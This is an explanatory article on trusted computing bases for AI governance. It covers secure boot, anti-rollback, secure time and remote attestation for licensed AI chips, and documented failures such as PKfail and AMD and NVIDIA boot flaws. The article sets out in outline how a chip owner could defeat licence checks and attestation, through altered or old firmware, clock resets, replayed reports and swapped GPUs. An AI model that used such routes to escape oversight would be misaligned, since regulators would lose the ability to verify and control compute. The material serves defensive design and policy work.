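# Trusted computing bases for AI governance: secure boot, anti-rollback, secure time and remote attestation

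## What a trusted computing base is, and what AI governance asks of one

A trusted computing base (TCB) is the set of hardware, firmware and software in a computer that must work correctly for a security rule to hold. Only a flaw inside the TCB should be able to break the rule. The idea comes from American military computing of the 1970s and 1980s, where the rule was usually that nobody may read a file above their clearance. In AI governance, the rule might be that a chip may run only under licence, or that a company must keep a complete log of its computing. A governance component is the part of an AI system that enforces or records compliance with such a rule, such as a licence check, a usage log or a safety filter. It often runs on a machine that belongs to the party it constrains, and is then only as secure as that machine's TCB.

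### From the reference monitor to the Orange Book

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted to let people with different security clearances, including programmers who could write and run any program, share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported for an expert panel that no commercially available system could do this safely. Manufacturers had built their controls to contain accidents, and a hostile programmer with an ordinary account could take over the operating system.

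The panel's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. One can picture the list as a table, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and the permitted actions (read, write, execute) in the cells. Anderson required any real implementation to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely. The study's second volume, Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), requires the mechanism to be small enough to prove correct.

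Anderson's worked example was a Honeywell computer, the HIS 635, with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, much as a reference monitor would. This check was not always invoked, because a program had to call on the operating system to read or write a file, and most of the operating system ran with the confinement switched off. If the operating system itself is treated as the checking mechanism, the mechanism had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for a complete analysis. Several teams had already broken into the system, so it was not tamper-proof either.

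Analysis is needed because hiring people to attack the system can reveal flaws, but a failed attack shows very little, since flaws may remain. Anderson concluded that after a failed attack the system's security is unknown, and noted that no known team had yet failed.

Eleven years later, the DoD Computer Security Center's *Department of Defense Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1983), usually called the Orange Book, turned these requirements into a grading scheme. The Center also wanted to grade ordinary commercial systems, many of which had no small, separate checking mechanism. It therefore used "trusted computing base" to mean whatever did the checking, from a compact security kernel to the entire system.

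The grades ran from division D, for systems that had failed evaluation, to division A. Division C required audit records and controls that users could set on their own files. Division B added mandatory rules based on security labels and required evidence that the developer had implemented a reference monitor. Division A required formal, mathematical verification methods. Higher divisions also required more testing. Evaluators had to devise at least five attacks of their own over one to three months for division C, and at least twenty-five over three to six months for division A.

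A rating described a product's strengths and weaknesses in the abstract. Even a product with the highest rating needed a separate certification before an agency could use it for a particular job in a particular place. The US standards agency NIST lists the DoD Computer Security Center's *DoD Rainbow Series* (1985), the set of manuals that includes the Orange Book, as withdrawn on 1 January 2000. An international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced the Orange Book.

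### Trusted means relied on

The word "trusted" misleads many newcomers. It means that people depend on a component, whether or not the component deserves it. *Trusted vs trustworthy computer systems* (microkerneldude, 2008) defines a trusted system as one that people rely on for security- or safety-critical work, and evaluation as the attempt to make sure that it deserves this reliance. Calling a component "trusted" therefore implies that its failure would do harm.

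*Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* makes the related point that a trusted system must be trusted *for* something. What belongs to a TCB therefore depends on the rule it enforces. If the rule is that users may not read each other's files, the TCB is roughly the processor and the operating system. If the rule is that a chip must stop when its licence runs out, the TCB also includes the licence check, the clock and the memory that stores the licence. The DoD Computer Security Center had allowed for this in 1983 by including application software in the TCB when that software enforces the rule, as it may in a device built for one application.

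The same document warns that confidence falls as the amount of code in the base rises. One reason is that each extra line could contain an error that matters. Another is that the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of components. Ten components form 45 pairs that can affect each other, and a hundred form 4,950. This is a strong argument for putting a licence check in a small, separate part of a chip rather than in the large body of software that manages a data centre.

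### Hashes, signatures, firmware, fuses and TEEs

A cryptographic hash is a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits, that a public formula computes from a file of any size. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and for a sound formula nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash, so the hash works as a fingerprint of the file. A machine can check gigabytes of code by computing the hash and comparing its 32 bytes with the expected value.

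A digital signature ties a file to whoever approved it. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may hold. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature over the file's hash, and anyone can then use the public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. Guessing a key is impractical. *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) calculates that eight billion people, each running a 128-core processor, would need about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years to search for one 256-bit key. That figure covers only guessing, and security also depends on certain mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers, staying hard and on the signer not losing the private key. A signature does not expire by itself, so it remains mathematically valid even after the signer discovers that the file contains a dangerous bug.

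Firmware is the low-level software that starts and runs a chip. Manufacturers usually keep most of it in rewritable memory so that they can repair it, but this means an attacker may be able to rewrite it too. Fuses, by contrast, are tiny elements in the chip that an electrical pulse changes permanently. A row of them can hold a value that later software cannot undo, such as the hash of the manufacturer's public key. These fuses often form part of the root of trust, the small part of a chip, fixed at manufacture, that every later check relies on. A chip needs this starting point because otherwise each program that checks another would need a further program to check it.

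A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a processor shielded from the machine's operating system and operator. Code inside it can use a secret key that is meant to stay hidden even from an administrator who controls all the other software on the machine.

### When the owner is the adversary

Anderson's malicious user had only an account on the computer. Anderson acknowledged that the reference monitor depends on physical protection for the machine, protected communication lines and reliable identification of every user. These assumptions were reasonable because the Air Force owned the computer, wanted the rule enforced and could post a guard at the door.

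A governance rule reverses this, because the company that bought the chips may profit from breaking the rule, and it employs the guard at the door. It may have physical possession of the hardware for years. It can buy a dozen chips, destroy eleven learning how to open them, and use that knowledge on the twelfth. It can disconnect the network, refuse updates, disturb the supply voltage at a chosen instant, or tap the wires between processor and memory. If the owner is a state, it can also assign national laboratories to the attack, and it need not fear its own courts.

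Much of the relevant technology serves the cloud security market, where the problem is similar but milder. A bank that rents a provider's machine wants to keep its data from the provider's staff, so there too the protection works against the machine's owner. But the provider sells that protection, has a reputation to lose and keeps strangers away from the hardware. The bank runs its own software inside the TEE and can withhold its data if something looks wrong. Under a governance rule, the same company may own both the machine and the work running on it, and perhaps nobody on the premises wants the check to succeed. The party that needs protection is a regulator somewhere else, who sees the machine through messages that travel over the owner's network. The regulator can withhold the company's next licence.

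Security proofs for AI oversight do not always cover an owner who tampers with the hardware. Wang and colleagues place a rule-enforcement module between an AI system and the machinery it controls, and protect the module with signed code and a trusted platform module (TPM), a separate security chip that helps to establish which software a machine has started. They assume the attacker is an AI of "infinite intelligence" that knows every line of the source code, but they exclude hardware attacks. A proof on those terms might be sound against a hostile program and still give no assurance against an owner with physical access to the machine.

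### A licensed chip, and four ways to defeat it

An AI chip might be designed to compute only while it holds a signed licence, and to report to a regulator. The licence is a short file, signed by the regulator, that contains the chip's serial number, an allowance of, say, 2,000 hours, and an expiry date, such as 31 March. Firmware on the chip checks the signature, compares the expiry date with the clock, subtracts the hours already used from the allowance and, if everything is in order, lets the processor run. Once a month the chip sends the regulator its firmware version and the hours it has used. Published licensing designs are more elaborate, but this example shows what they need.

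The result of the check depends on the code that performs it, the data in storage and the time. The regulator learns the result from the report. The owner can attack any of these four.

**Altered code.** The owner installs a modified copy of the firmware in which the licence check always returns "valid". The owner still cannot forge the regulator's signature on the licence, but no longer needs to, because the firmware does not check it. The chip therefore needs *secure boot*, a start-up sequence in which each stage runs the next only if its signature is valid. The altered firmware does not run because it lacks the manufacturer's signature.

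**Old code and old data.** Suppose version 3 of the firmware has a bug that lets a user skip the licence check, and the manufacturer fixes it in version 4. Version 3 still has a genuine signature, so an owner who reinstalls it passes secure boot and gets the bug back. The owner can also restore old data. They copy the chip's storage on the first day of the licence, use all 2,000 hours, then write the copy back, which resets the meter to zero. Both are examples of *rollback*, which means returning a machine to older software or saved data that it still accepts as valid. To prevent this, the chip needs a record that the owner cannot reset, such as a monotonic counter, a stored number that can only increase.

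**A stopped clock.** Suppose now that the firmware is genuine and current, and nobody has restored anything. On 30 March the owner sets the clock back to 1 March, and repeats this every month. The chip checks the licence's expiry date against this clock, so the date never arrives. Removing the clock's battery or feeding the chip false time over the network may also work. The allowance of hours would still run out, but a licence with only an expiry date would last for ever. The chip needs *secure time*, a source of time that its owner cannot stop or reset unnoticed.

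**A false report.** The other three guarantees keep the chip within its licence, but they give the regulator no way to confirm this. The owner could use an ordinary laptop to send a monthly message reporting version 4 and 1,200 hours, or record one accurate report and resend it after tampering with the chip. The regulator needs *remote attestation*, a signed report that lets a distant verifier check the hardware and loaded software of another machine, called the prover. The report must be signed with a key that exists only inside a genuine chip, and it needs freshness, the assurance that it is current and not a replay. A verifier can obtain this by sending a nonce, a random number used once, which the chip must include in its signed report.

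These guarantees depend on each other. An accurate attestation that version 3 is running does not help a regulator who is unaware of a bug in version 3. An owner can roll back a clock that keeps its last reading in ordinary storage. Secure boot checks firmware only at startup, so an owner who later exploits a bug in approved firmware can make the chip misbehave even though every signature was valid. The DoD Computer Security Center asked for continuous protection of the enforcement mechanisms for this sort of reason. The risk is also another reason to keep the base small, so that there are fewer bugs to exploit. All of these guarantees assume that the owner cannot extract keys or rewrite state by opening the chip.

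### What a sound base leaves open

If the base does all this, the regulator knows which code is running on a particular chip and under which licence, but that doesn't show whether the AI model on the chip behaves well.

*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) describes a design for agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools. The design puts the policy engine, the audit log and the code that mediates each action inside the TCB, and the language model outside it. Deterministic code checks each action the model proposes before it is carried out. If the rules forbid an agent to send email, it cannot send email, whatever text the model generates. But some rules need judgement. Whether a document is sensitive, for example, may depend on a statistical classifier. Sharma and Shah accept that this classifier sits outside the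 deterministic core, so the TCB can reliably enforce its decisions but cannot ensure that they are correct.

A safety filter is in the same position. The base can help to show that the approved filter examined every answer, but the filter may still have missed a harmful one. A certified AI system is one that an outside body has examined, in an identified version, and declared to meet stated requirements. The base can help to show that the running version is the one examined, but it cannot correct a poor examination. Wang and colleagues likewise assume that people can write rules which, if fully enforced, would keep critical systems from threatening society, a large assumption that hardware cannot make true.

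The other gap is undeclared machines. A designer can ensure that a reference monitor is always invoked within one computer, but no chip can do the equivalent across a country, because a machine without the governance component sends no report and fails no check. A company with licensed chips in one building and unlicensed ones across the street could send truthful reports from the licensed chips every month. The regulator would need sales records, customs data or inspectors to find the others.

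## Secure boot, from 1990s PCs to AI chips

Researchers worked out secure boot, the defence against altered firmware, for ordinary PCs in the 1990s. AI chips now start in much the same way.

### The AEGIS design

*A Secure and Reliable Bootstrap Architecture* (Arbaugh, Farber and Smith, 1996) described AEGIS, a secure start-up sequence for the IBM PC. Designers of secure operating systems had often declared start-up code part of the trusted computing base (TCB), which meant trusting it without checking it. Arbaugh and colleagues thought this gave users a false sense of security, because users can't rely on an operating system loaded by an unchecked program.

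AEGIS divides start-up into levels. Level 0 is a small section of trusted code and the signatures, certificates and recovery code it needs. Level 1 is the rest of the BIOS, the PC's built-in firmware. Level 2 is the firmware on expansion cards such as graphics cards. Level 3 is the short program on the disk that loads the operating system, and level 4 is the operating system. Before handing over control, the running code computes a hash of the code that runs next and checks it against a stored signature.

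Write Lᵢ for the code at level i, Vᵢ for the check that level i performs, and Iᵢ for the statement that level i is intact. In the ideal case, the chain is then:

I₀ = true

Iᵢ₊₁ = Iᵢ and Vᵢ(Lᵢ₊₁)

The first line is an assumption, because nothing checks level 0. The second line defines a level as intact only if the level below it is intact and has found the higher level's signature valid. A valid signature on the operating system proves nothing if someone has altered the BIOS that checked it. A PC may have several expansion cards, so AEGIS requires every card to pass. A new card or operating system without a stored signature fails the check, even if it is harmless.

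When a check fails, the machine can issue a warning and continue, but it may then run malicious code. It can also refuse to run the component, but then an attacker can disable the machine by damaging one file. AEGIS instead fetches a verified copy from a memory card or a trusted computer on the network, then restarts. Arbaugh and colleagues wanted this for equipment that had to stay in service, such as network switches. Refusal would probably be enough for a regulator of licensed chips, since an owner who damages the firmware disables only their own chip.

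Arbaugh and colleagues estimated that the checks would add only about 0.17 seconds to the start-up of a PC with a 90 MHz Pentium processor.

AEGIS assumes that the attacker is unable or unwilling to replace the motherboard or the BIOS. That was reasonable for an office PC, but the owner of a licensed chip may be both able and willing. Modern designs therefore move the starting point inside the processor. The details differ between manufacturers, but a typical sequence runs as follows:

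1. When the power comes on, the processor runs its boot ROM, a short program that the manufacturer has built permanently into the silicon.
2. The boot ROM copies the first piece of rewritable firmware into memory inside the chip, so that nobody can easily swap it after the check.
3. The firmware file includes the manufacturer's public key. The boot ROM computes the hash of this key and compares it with the hash in the chip's fuses. Fuses take up space, so storing a 32-byte hash is cheaper than storing a key that may be several hundred bytes long.
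4. If the key is genuine, the boot ROM uses it to check the signature on the firmware. If the signature is valid, the firmware runs. Otherwise the chip halts or tries a backup copy.
5. That firmware checks the next piece in the same way, and so on up the chain.

### UEFI Secure Boot and its keys

Most PCs and servers now use firmware that follows the UEFI standard, the successor to the BIOS. A PC has to run software from many companies, so one manufacturer's key is not enough. UEFI Secure Boot keeps four stores of certificates and hashes. The table is based on *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote for system administrators.

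| Store | What it does | Whose signature can change it | Usual entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Key (PK) | Sits at the top of the hierarchy; one per machine | The PK holder's | The PC maker's certificate |
| Key Exchange Key (KEK) | Approves changes to the two lists below | The PK holder's | Certificates from Microsoft and the PC maker |
| Allow list (DB) | Identifies software that may run | A PK or KEK holder's | Mostly Microsoft certificates, sometimes the PC maker's or a software vendor's |
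| Deny list (DBX) | Identifies revoked software | A PK or KEK holder's | Mostly hashes of individual programs |

The firmware checks the deny list first and blocks any program that matches an entry, even one with a valid signature. It then runs programs that match the allow list and blocks everything else. These checks continue up to the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system. The bootloader must then continue the chain by checking the operating system.

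Secure Boot withdraws approvals through a deny list, which has limited room. According to the NSA, BlackLotus, malware that used a flaw in a Windows bootloader, led to more entries than many machines' memory could hold. Replacing the top-level certificates is also slow. Microsoft is replacing its 2011 Secure Boot certificates, which expire between June and October 2026, and the change may affect Windows machines made as far back as 2012.

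### Measured boot records what secure boot would refuse

Measured boot takes a different approach to unapproved code. Each stage measures the next one and sends the result to a TPM, the separate security chip mentioned earlier, but then runs the next stage whatever the result. The TPM has 24 registers for these measurements, and no program can write to them directly. As Lacko and Švenda (2026), in *TPMSpy*, explain, software can only "extend" a register, which works like this:

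new value = hash(old value followed by the new measurement)

Suppose the owner installs an altered bootloader. The firmware measures it and enters its hash into the register before running it. The bootloader can then add further measurements but cannot remove its own, so the final value will differ from the expected one. Remote attestation later sends this value to a verifier.

Secure boot runs only firmware that the signer has already approved. Measured boot records which firmware was loaded and leaves the judgment to whoever reads the record, so a regulator could assess a chip's firmware without holding any signing key. A licensed chip would ideally have both, so that altered firmware does not run and the regulator can confirm which approved version did. A device can have one without the other, and NSA warns that administrators may see a TPM report and wrongly assume that Secure Boot is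 active.

A record is useful only if it is complete and predictable. Lacko and Švenda placed a relay between virtual computers and a software version of a TPM to see every measurement. They tested Linux systems with versions of systemd, a widely used set of start-up software, from 2020 to 2025. They found no common pattern, several undocumented changes, and inconsistent measurements that made reliable attestation impossible on some set-ups. Nobody had attacked these machines, so a verifier who saw an unexpected value could not easily have told tampering from ordinary variation. An AI chip that runs firmware from a single manufacturer should be easier to verify, but the server around it has the same problem.

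### What NVIDIA documents about its AI chips

NVIDIA's H100 is a GPU, a processor that performs many calculations in parallel. It belongs to the company's Hopper generation, which was followed by Blackwell. The company white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes an on-chip root of trust that verifies a fused key and the firmware. The GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and hardware prevents changes to the loaded firmware until the next reset.

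*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024), which proposes licensing AI chips, quotes NVIDIA's product brief for one version of the H100. The brief describes a device called the CEC, which authenticates the GPU's stored firmware before letting the GPU start. It also lists rollback protection and key revocation, which lets a chip stop accepting a signing key, for instance after a leak. Chips commonly do this by storing the hashes of several keys and burning a fuse to cancel one of them. NVIDIA says it added encrypted firmware, firmware revocation and countermeasures against fault injection in Turing and Ampere, the GPU generations before Hopper.

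Much of the rest is undocumented. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, tried to reconstruct how the H100 starts in its protected mode. They added logging to the open-source parts of NVIDIA's software, intercepted calls in the closed parts, and compared the results with the company's patents. They concluded that a small processor called the FSP starts first, through its own secure boot. The host computer's driver then sends the FSP more firmware. The FSP checks NVIDIA's signatures on this firmware before starting it on a second processor, which manages the GPU.

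They could not observe the FSP directly because its firmware is closed. It is also unclear which processor handles attestation. In an NVIDIA talk it is the FSP, but in the patents it is another processor, SEC2. Gu and colleagues argue that this does not affect security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. That seems right for a cloud customer who has decided to trust NVIDIA. But an outside evaluator cannot tell whether the checking mechanism meets the 1972 requirement of being small enough to analyse completely, because nobody outside the company can see how large it is.

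The GPU's protected mode also requires a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor, which has its own start-up chain. NVIDIA's signature does not show that the firmware contains a licence check, or that the check works.

### Caliptra and OpenTitan

Two open projects try to make the root of trust inspectable. Google and lowRISC, a not-for-profit engineering company, launched OpenTitan in 2019 as an open design for a complete security chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Caliptra in 2022. It is a block of circuitry that a manufacturer builds into a larger processor to give the chip an identity and measure the firmware that runs at startup.

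Both projects publish their hardware designs and start-up code, so outsiders can run the designs in simulation and look for mistakes in the boot ROM before a manufacturer makes it permanent. They can also compile the published firmware and compare its hash with that of the signed version, provided the build process gives the same result every time. If the hashes match, the signature covers the code that people have reviewed.

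Publishing a chip's design does not prove that a particular chip matches it. A manufacturer or someone in the supply chain could have altered the circuit, and checking may require destroying the chip. Caliptra also sits inside processors whose other parts can remain closed. It might give a regulator good reason to believe that a GPU started firmware with a particular hash, even if the regulator cannot read that firmware.

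### How secure boot fails

The largest public failure of signing keys is PKfail, which the firmware security company Binarly disclosed in July 2024. American Megatrends International (AMI) and other firmware suppliers had given PC makers sample platform keys for testing, with labels such as "DO NOT TRUST", and many makers never replaced them. Binarly found 22 of these keys across almost 900 devices. The keys appeared in more than 10% of the tens of thousands of firmware files it had collected, and the affected files dated from May 2012 to June 2024.

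The secret half of one key had also appeared on a public website, behind a four-character password. TechSpot reports that this leak affected over 200 product models. Anyone with the key and access to an affected machine could rewrite its allow and deny lists and run any start-up code, while Secure Boot still appeared to be on.

*PKfail Two Months Later* (Pagani, 2024) reported on 10,095 firmware files that people had uploaded to Binarly's checking service. Of these, 791 (7.8%) contained a test key. Affected products included medical devices, cash machines and voting machines. The uploaders were not a random sample, but the figure is close to the 8% that Binarly had found among firmware from the previous four years. One of the keys had a certificate that expired in 2012, but Pagani found it in devices still on the market in 2024, so the expiry date evidently gave no protection.

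CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, says the remedy is to update the firmware or use a tool that replaces the key. Most PC owners want to do this, but the owner of a licensed chip might prefer a machine that accepts a leaked key, and could keep it offline so that the revocation never arrives.

Flaws in the boot ROM are harder to repair, because nobody can rewrite it after manufacture. In April 2018 researchers published such a flaw in NVIDIA's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch console. Nintendo had already sold more than 14 million consoles, and owners could use the flaw to run software Nintendo had not approved. Only newly made chips had the permanent fix.

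Server processors have had similar trouble. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, exploited a flaw in the boot ROM of the security processor inside AMD's EPYC Milan chips. AMD had acknowledged the flaw in 2021 without giving technical details, and had also failed to properly write-protect certain fuses. The two weaknesses together let Shen and Qin run their own firmware and extract the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. An attacker with that secret can forge a report for any firmware version, so a report no longer proves that a machine is up to date. The attack needs no physical tampering. Shen and Qin demonstrated it on one generation of processors, the first to support AMD's current form of protected virtual machine.

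Secure boot can fail even when its code contains no mistakes. In fault injection, an attacker physically disturbs a chip, for instance through its supply voltage, so that it makes an error during a check. In 2021 researchers at the Technical University of Berlin used this technique on AMD's security processor to run firmware that AMD had never signed on all three generations of EPYC processor then available. Shen and Qin note that the usual security model for confidential computing excludes physical attacks, so it does not cover what the owner of a licensed chip might do.

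Some machines support secure boot but don't use it. AMD's Platform Secure Boot ties a computer's main firmware to a key whose hash the computer maker burns into the processor's fuses, and the maker has to set this up correctly at the factory. In August 2024, Enrique Nissim and Krzysztof Okupski of the security company IOActive reported that it was misconfigured on the large majority of the systems they had tested. On such a machine, malicious firmware can survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system. Their sample was not representative, so it can't be used to estimate how common the problem is across the market, but the result does mean that a regulator should not infer from a data sheet that a particular machine enforces secure boot. Makers also have a reason to hesitate before burning the fuses, because doing so is irreversible and stops the processor from working in another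 company's computers.

### Who holds the signing key

The NSA describes the goal of Secure Boot as restricting start-up software to what the machine's owner trusts. Most PC owners leave that judgement to Microsoft, which signs software after quality and safety tests, but they can install their own keys instead. The buyer of an H100 can't do this for the GPU's firmware, because the chip accepts only firmware signed by NVIDIA.

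The holder of a signing key decides what every chip of a given model may run. It can approve new restrictions, withdraw old approvals and refuse to sign a competitor's software. Anyone who steals the key gains much of the same power, and so does a government that can give the manufacturer orders. A foreign buyer therefore has to trust both the manufacturer and its government, which is one reason Chinese authorities have questioned NVIDIA about possible backdoors.

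A regulator depends on the manufacturer too. In Petrie's design, the chip uses the regulator's public key, stored in its firmware, to check that licences are genuine. The manufacturer's signature protects the firmware, including that key. But whoever can sign firmware can also replace the key or delete the licence check, so the regulator could lose control of the chips even if its own private key is secure. Petrie warns that someone could steal the manufacturer's key or persuade an employee to produce modified firmware.

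### The trusted computing dispute

A similar argument took place over PCs in the early 2000s, when companies including Intel, IBM and Microsoft were developing the TPM and related technology under the name "trusted computing". Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge (not the James Anderson who wrote the 1972 Air Force study), argued in a widely read FAQ that trusted computing would move control of a PC from its owner to the companies that wrote its software. He warned that a software company could lock customers' documents to its own programs, and that an authority could have documents deleted remotely. Richard Stallman, founder of the free software movement, called it "treacherous computing" in a 2002 essay, because others could make the computer act against its user.

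In a 2003 paper for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, Seth Schoen accepted that much of the technology helped owners protect themselves. His main objection was to remote attestation, which would let a bank or a website turn away people who used software it disliked. He proposed an "owner override", which would let an owner who was physically present at the computer make it report that it was running whatever software the owner chose. Outsiders could then no longer dictate what software owners ran, and owners would keep their protection against break-ins because an intruder on the network could not use the override.

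An owner override would defeat a governance use, because the owner could run firmware with no licence check while the chip sent the regulator a signed statement that the approved version was running. A rule that let owners install their own signing keys, as on a PC, would do similar damage, because altered firmware signed with those keys would pass secure boot.

A milder version would let the chip's owner run any firmware but have the chip report truthfully when it is not the approved one, as measured boot allows. This might be enough where the regulator mainly needs evidence and can punish the owner afterwards, but it could not enforce a rule that unlicensed chips must not compute, because the chip would still run.

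Other replies to the objection keep the restriction but limit the power of whoever controls it, for example by requiring several signatures. Petrie suggests that licences might need approval from several regulators, or from some fraction of them, such as two-thirds. The same rule could apply to firmware, so that neither the manufacturer nor a single government could introduce a backdoor alone. However, any party whose signature is essential could then block an urgent security fix. Caliptra already allows for a second signature from the chip's owner. This lets the owner veto new firmware but not run their own, although they could also use the veto to keep a bug that is useful to them.

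Manufacturers could also record signed firmware in a public log that nobody can edit unnoticed, and chips or verifiers could accept only versions in the log. A manufacturer could then no longer secretly give one customer a special version. Apple has published such a log since 2024 for the servers behind Private Cloud Compute, its AI service. A log shows only that a version exists, so people still have to examine what is in it.

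Letting owners read the rules addresses the fear of secret functions. If the firmware's source code is open and anyone can reproduce the signed file from it, the owner can confirm that a licence check counts hours and does not also copy their data or contain a hidden off switch. The owner still cannot change the rule, so this would not have satisfied Stallman. With closed or encrypted firmware, both the owner and the regulator have to trust the manufacturer's account of what the check does.

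## Remote attestation, from the TPM to AI accelerators

Measured boot stores a record of the firmware inside the machine, but the owner controls all communication out of the machine and could send a false record. In remote attestation, the machine signs the record before sending it to an outsider, so the owner cannot forge it as long as the signing key stays secret. The method began with the TPM, and AI chips now use a version of it.

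### Roles and steps

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, gave the field a common vocabulary. Their document, usually called RFC 9334, comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, although this one is informational. Its main roles fit the licensed chip like this:

| Role in RFC 9334 | Task | Licensed-chip example |
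|---|---|---|
| Attester (the prover) | Produces evidence about itself | The AI chip |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | A laboratory working for the regulator |
| Relying party | Makes a decision based on the result | The regulator's licensing office |
| Endorser | Vouches for the chip's ability to measure and sign | The manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements to expect | The manufacturer or an auditor |

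A check then runs as follows:

1. The verifier sends the chip a nonce.
2. The chip collects the measurements it recorded as its firmware loaded.
3. The chip signs the nonce and the measurements together with its attestation key.
4. The chip returns this report with a chain of certificates. The manufacturer's root key signs the certificate of an intermediate key, which signs the certificate of the chip's own key.
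5. The verifier follows the chain up to a copy of the root key that it already holds. It confirms that the manufacturer has not revoked any certificate, then checks the report's signature and nonce.
6. The verifier compares the measurements with the reference values.
7. The verifier signs a result, and the relying party decides what to do, for instance whether to renew the licence.

The last step must have a consequence. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the industry body behind the TPM standard, warns that a verifier does nothing for security if it only logs reports where nobody checks them. It also warns about false alarms, because working hardware worth millions of dollars can be condemned over one bad signal. A regulator who switched off chips at every mismatch would need measurements far more predictable than those Lacko and Švenda found on Linux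 machines.

When the verifier and the relying party are separate, the result can reach the relying party in two ways. In the "passport" model, the chip's owner gets a signed result from the verifier and can show it to several regulators. In the "background check" model, each regulator receives the original report and forwards it to a verifier it trusts. Rival governments would probably prefer background checks. Owners might object, because a report can reveal weak firmware, which helps attackers.

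A nonce proves that the chip signed the report after the verifier sent the request, but the measurements in the report may be months old if the chip has not restarted. Birkholz and colleagues describe two alternatives to nonces. One is a signed timestamp, which needs a trustworthy clock that many TEEs lack. The other is a number that a central server periodically sends to everyone. The verifier then doesn't have to store a separate nonce for each machine, which would help a regulator with a million chips to check.

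### Why changes in order and omissions show

Measured boot updates a TPM register by hashing the old value concatenated with the new measurement. To see why this exposes changes, suppose a toy "hash" multiplies the old value by 3, adds the measurement and keeps the last two digits. The register starts at 0, and the measurements are 12 for the firmware, 45 for the bootloader and 31 for the operating system.

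| What the machine loads | Register after each step | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware, bootloader, operating system | 12, 81, 74 | 74 |
| Firmware, operating system, bootloader | 12, 67, 46 | 46 |
| Firmware, operating system | 12, 67 | 67 |

A verifier who expects 74 notices both the swap and the omission. The toy formula is easy to cheat, though. If an attacker alters the bootloader so that its measurement is 50, the final value becomes 89, but the attacker can restore 74 by adding one more measurement of 7. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a correction with a real hash function.

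The machine usually also sends a list of the individual measurements. The verifier repeats the calculation to confirm that the list produces the signed value, and can then use the list to see which component changed.

The register has no record of a component that was never measured. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a TPM depends on other software to supply its measurements. If an attacker controls the first program that measures anything, that program can load altered firmware and record the approved firmware's hash instead. The chain of measurements has to start from code that the owner cannot replace, so attestation needs a root of trust, just as secure boot does.

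### From the TPM to confidential virtual machines

*PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) summarises how a TPM proves its identity. Each TPM holds an endorsement key, which its manufacturer can certify. The certified key lets a verifier confirm that a second key, the attestation key, belongs to a genuine TPM. The attestation key then signs a "quote", which contains the values of selected registers.

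To interpret a TPM's quote, the verifier has to recognise most of the software that started the machine, including the operating system. A TPM also doesn't hide a running program from the machine's administrator. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which reached the market in 2015, dealt with both problems by shielding part of a single program in an area called an enclave. The processor measures the enclave as it loads, and a special Intel enclave signs the quote, so the verifier no longer has to trust the operating system.

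An SGX quote does not cover the rest of the program, which runs outside the enclave. Sasaki and colleagues warn that a malicious program can call a genuine enclave with altered inputs or in the wrong order, and the enclave's report will still be valid. This could make a usage meter useless, because an enclave that adds up the hours supplied by the outside program would sign a false total if those hours were false.

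A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others, under the control of a program called the hypervisor. Confidential virtual machines extend protection to the entire virtual machine, shielding it from the hypervisor, so customers can run ordinary software without rewriting it. Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*, date this change to AMD's SEV-SNP in 2020 and Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) in 2021.

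*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains AMD's version in detail. As the hypervisor loads the virtual machine, AMD's security processor measures it one page of memory at a time. For each page, the processor hashes the previous result together with the page's address, type and permissions and a hash of its contents. As with the TPM register, loading the same pages in a different order gives a different final value.

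That value typically covers the virtual machine's firmware, the core of its operating system, the first files it needs, its start-up options and the processor's initial state. It excludes anything the machine later loads from a disk or the network. The signed report, about one kilobyte long, also contains the versions of the processor's firmware, a setting that shows whether anyone may debug the virtual machine, and 64 bytes that the software inside can fill with any data. TDX works similarly, but adds four registers that software can extend after launch.

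Thijsman and colleagues distinguish four levels of attestation: the hardware, its firmware, the operating system's core, and the remaining software. Basic deployments cover mainly the first two, and cloud providers do not always make evidence about the others available. A valid report may therefore omit the fourth level, which is usually where a safety filter or an inference log would be. To check either one, a regulator would have to insist on evidence that covers that level.

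### A virtual machine and its GPU

Large AI models do most of their computing on GPUs, which lie outside the processor that shields the virtual machine, so the GPU needs its own attestation report. According to Gu and colleagues, the factory burns a unique identity key into each H100, and the GPU derives its attestation key from a hierarchy of identities in the silicon. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes how a verifier checks the report. The GPU signs its measurements and the verifier's nonce. The verifier then reads the versions of the GPU's driver and start-up firmware, fetches NVIDIA's reference values for those versions, and compares every measurement with them.

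Suppose a regulator wants to confirm that an approved program, with its safety filter, is running in a virtual machine and using a GPU in protected mode. The owner could get a valid report from that virtual machine and another from a GPU in a different server, while sending the real work to an unprotected GPU. Using the same nonce for both reports would not prevent this, because the owner can pass it to both servers.

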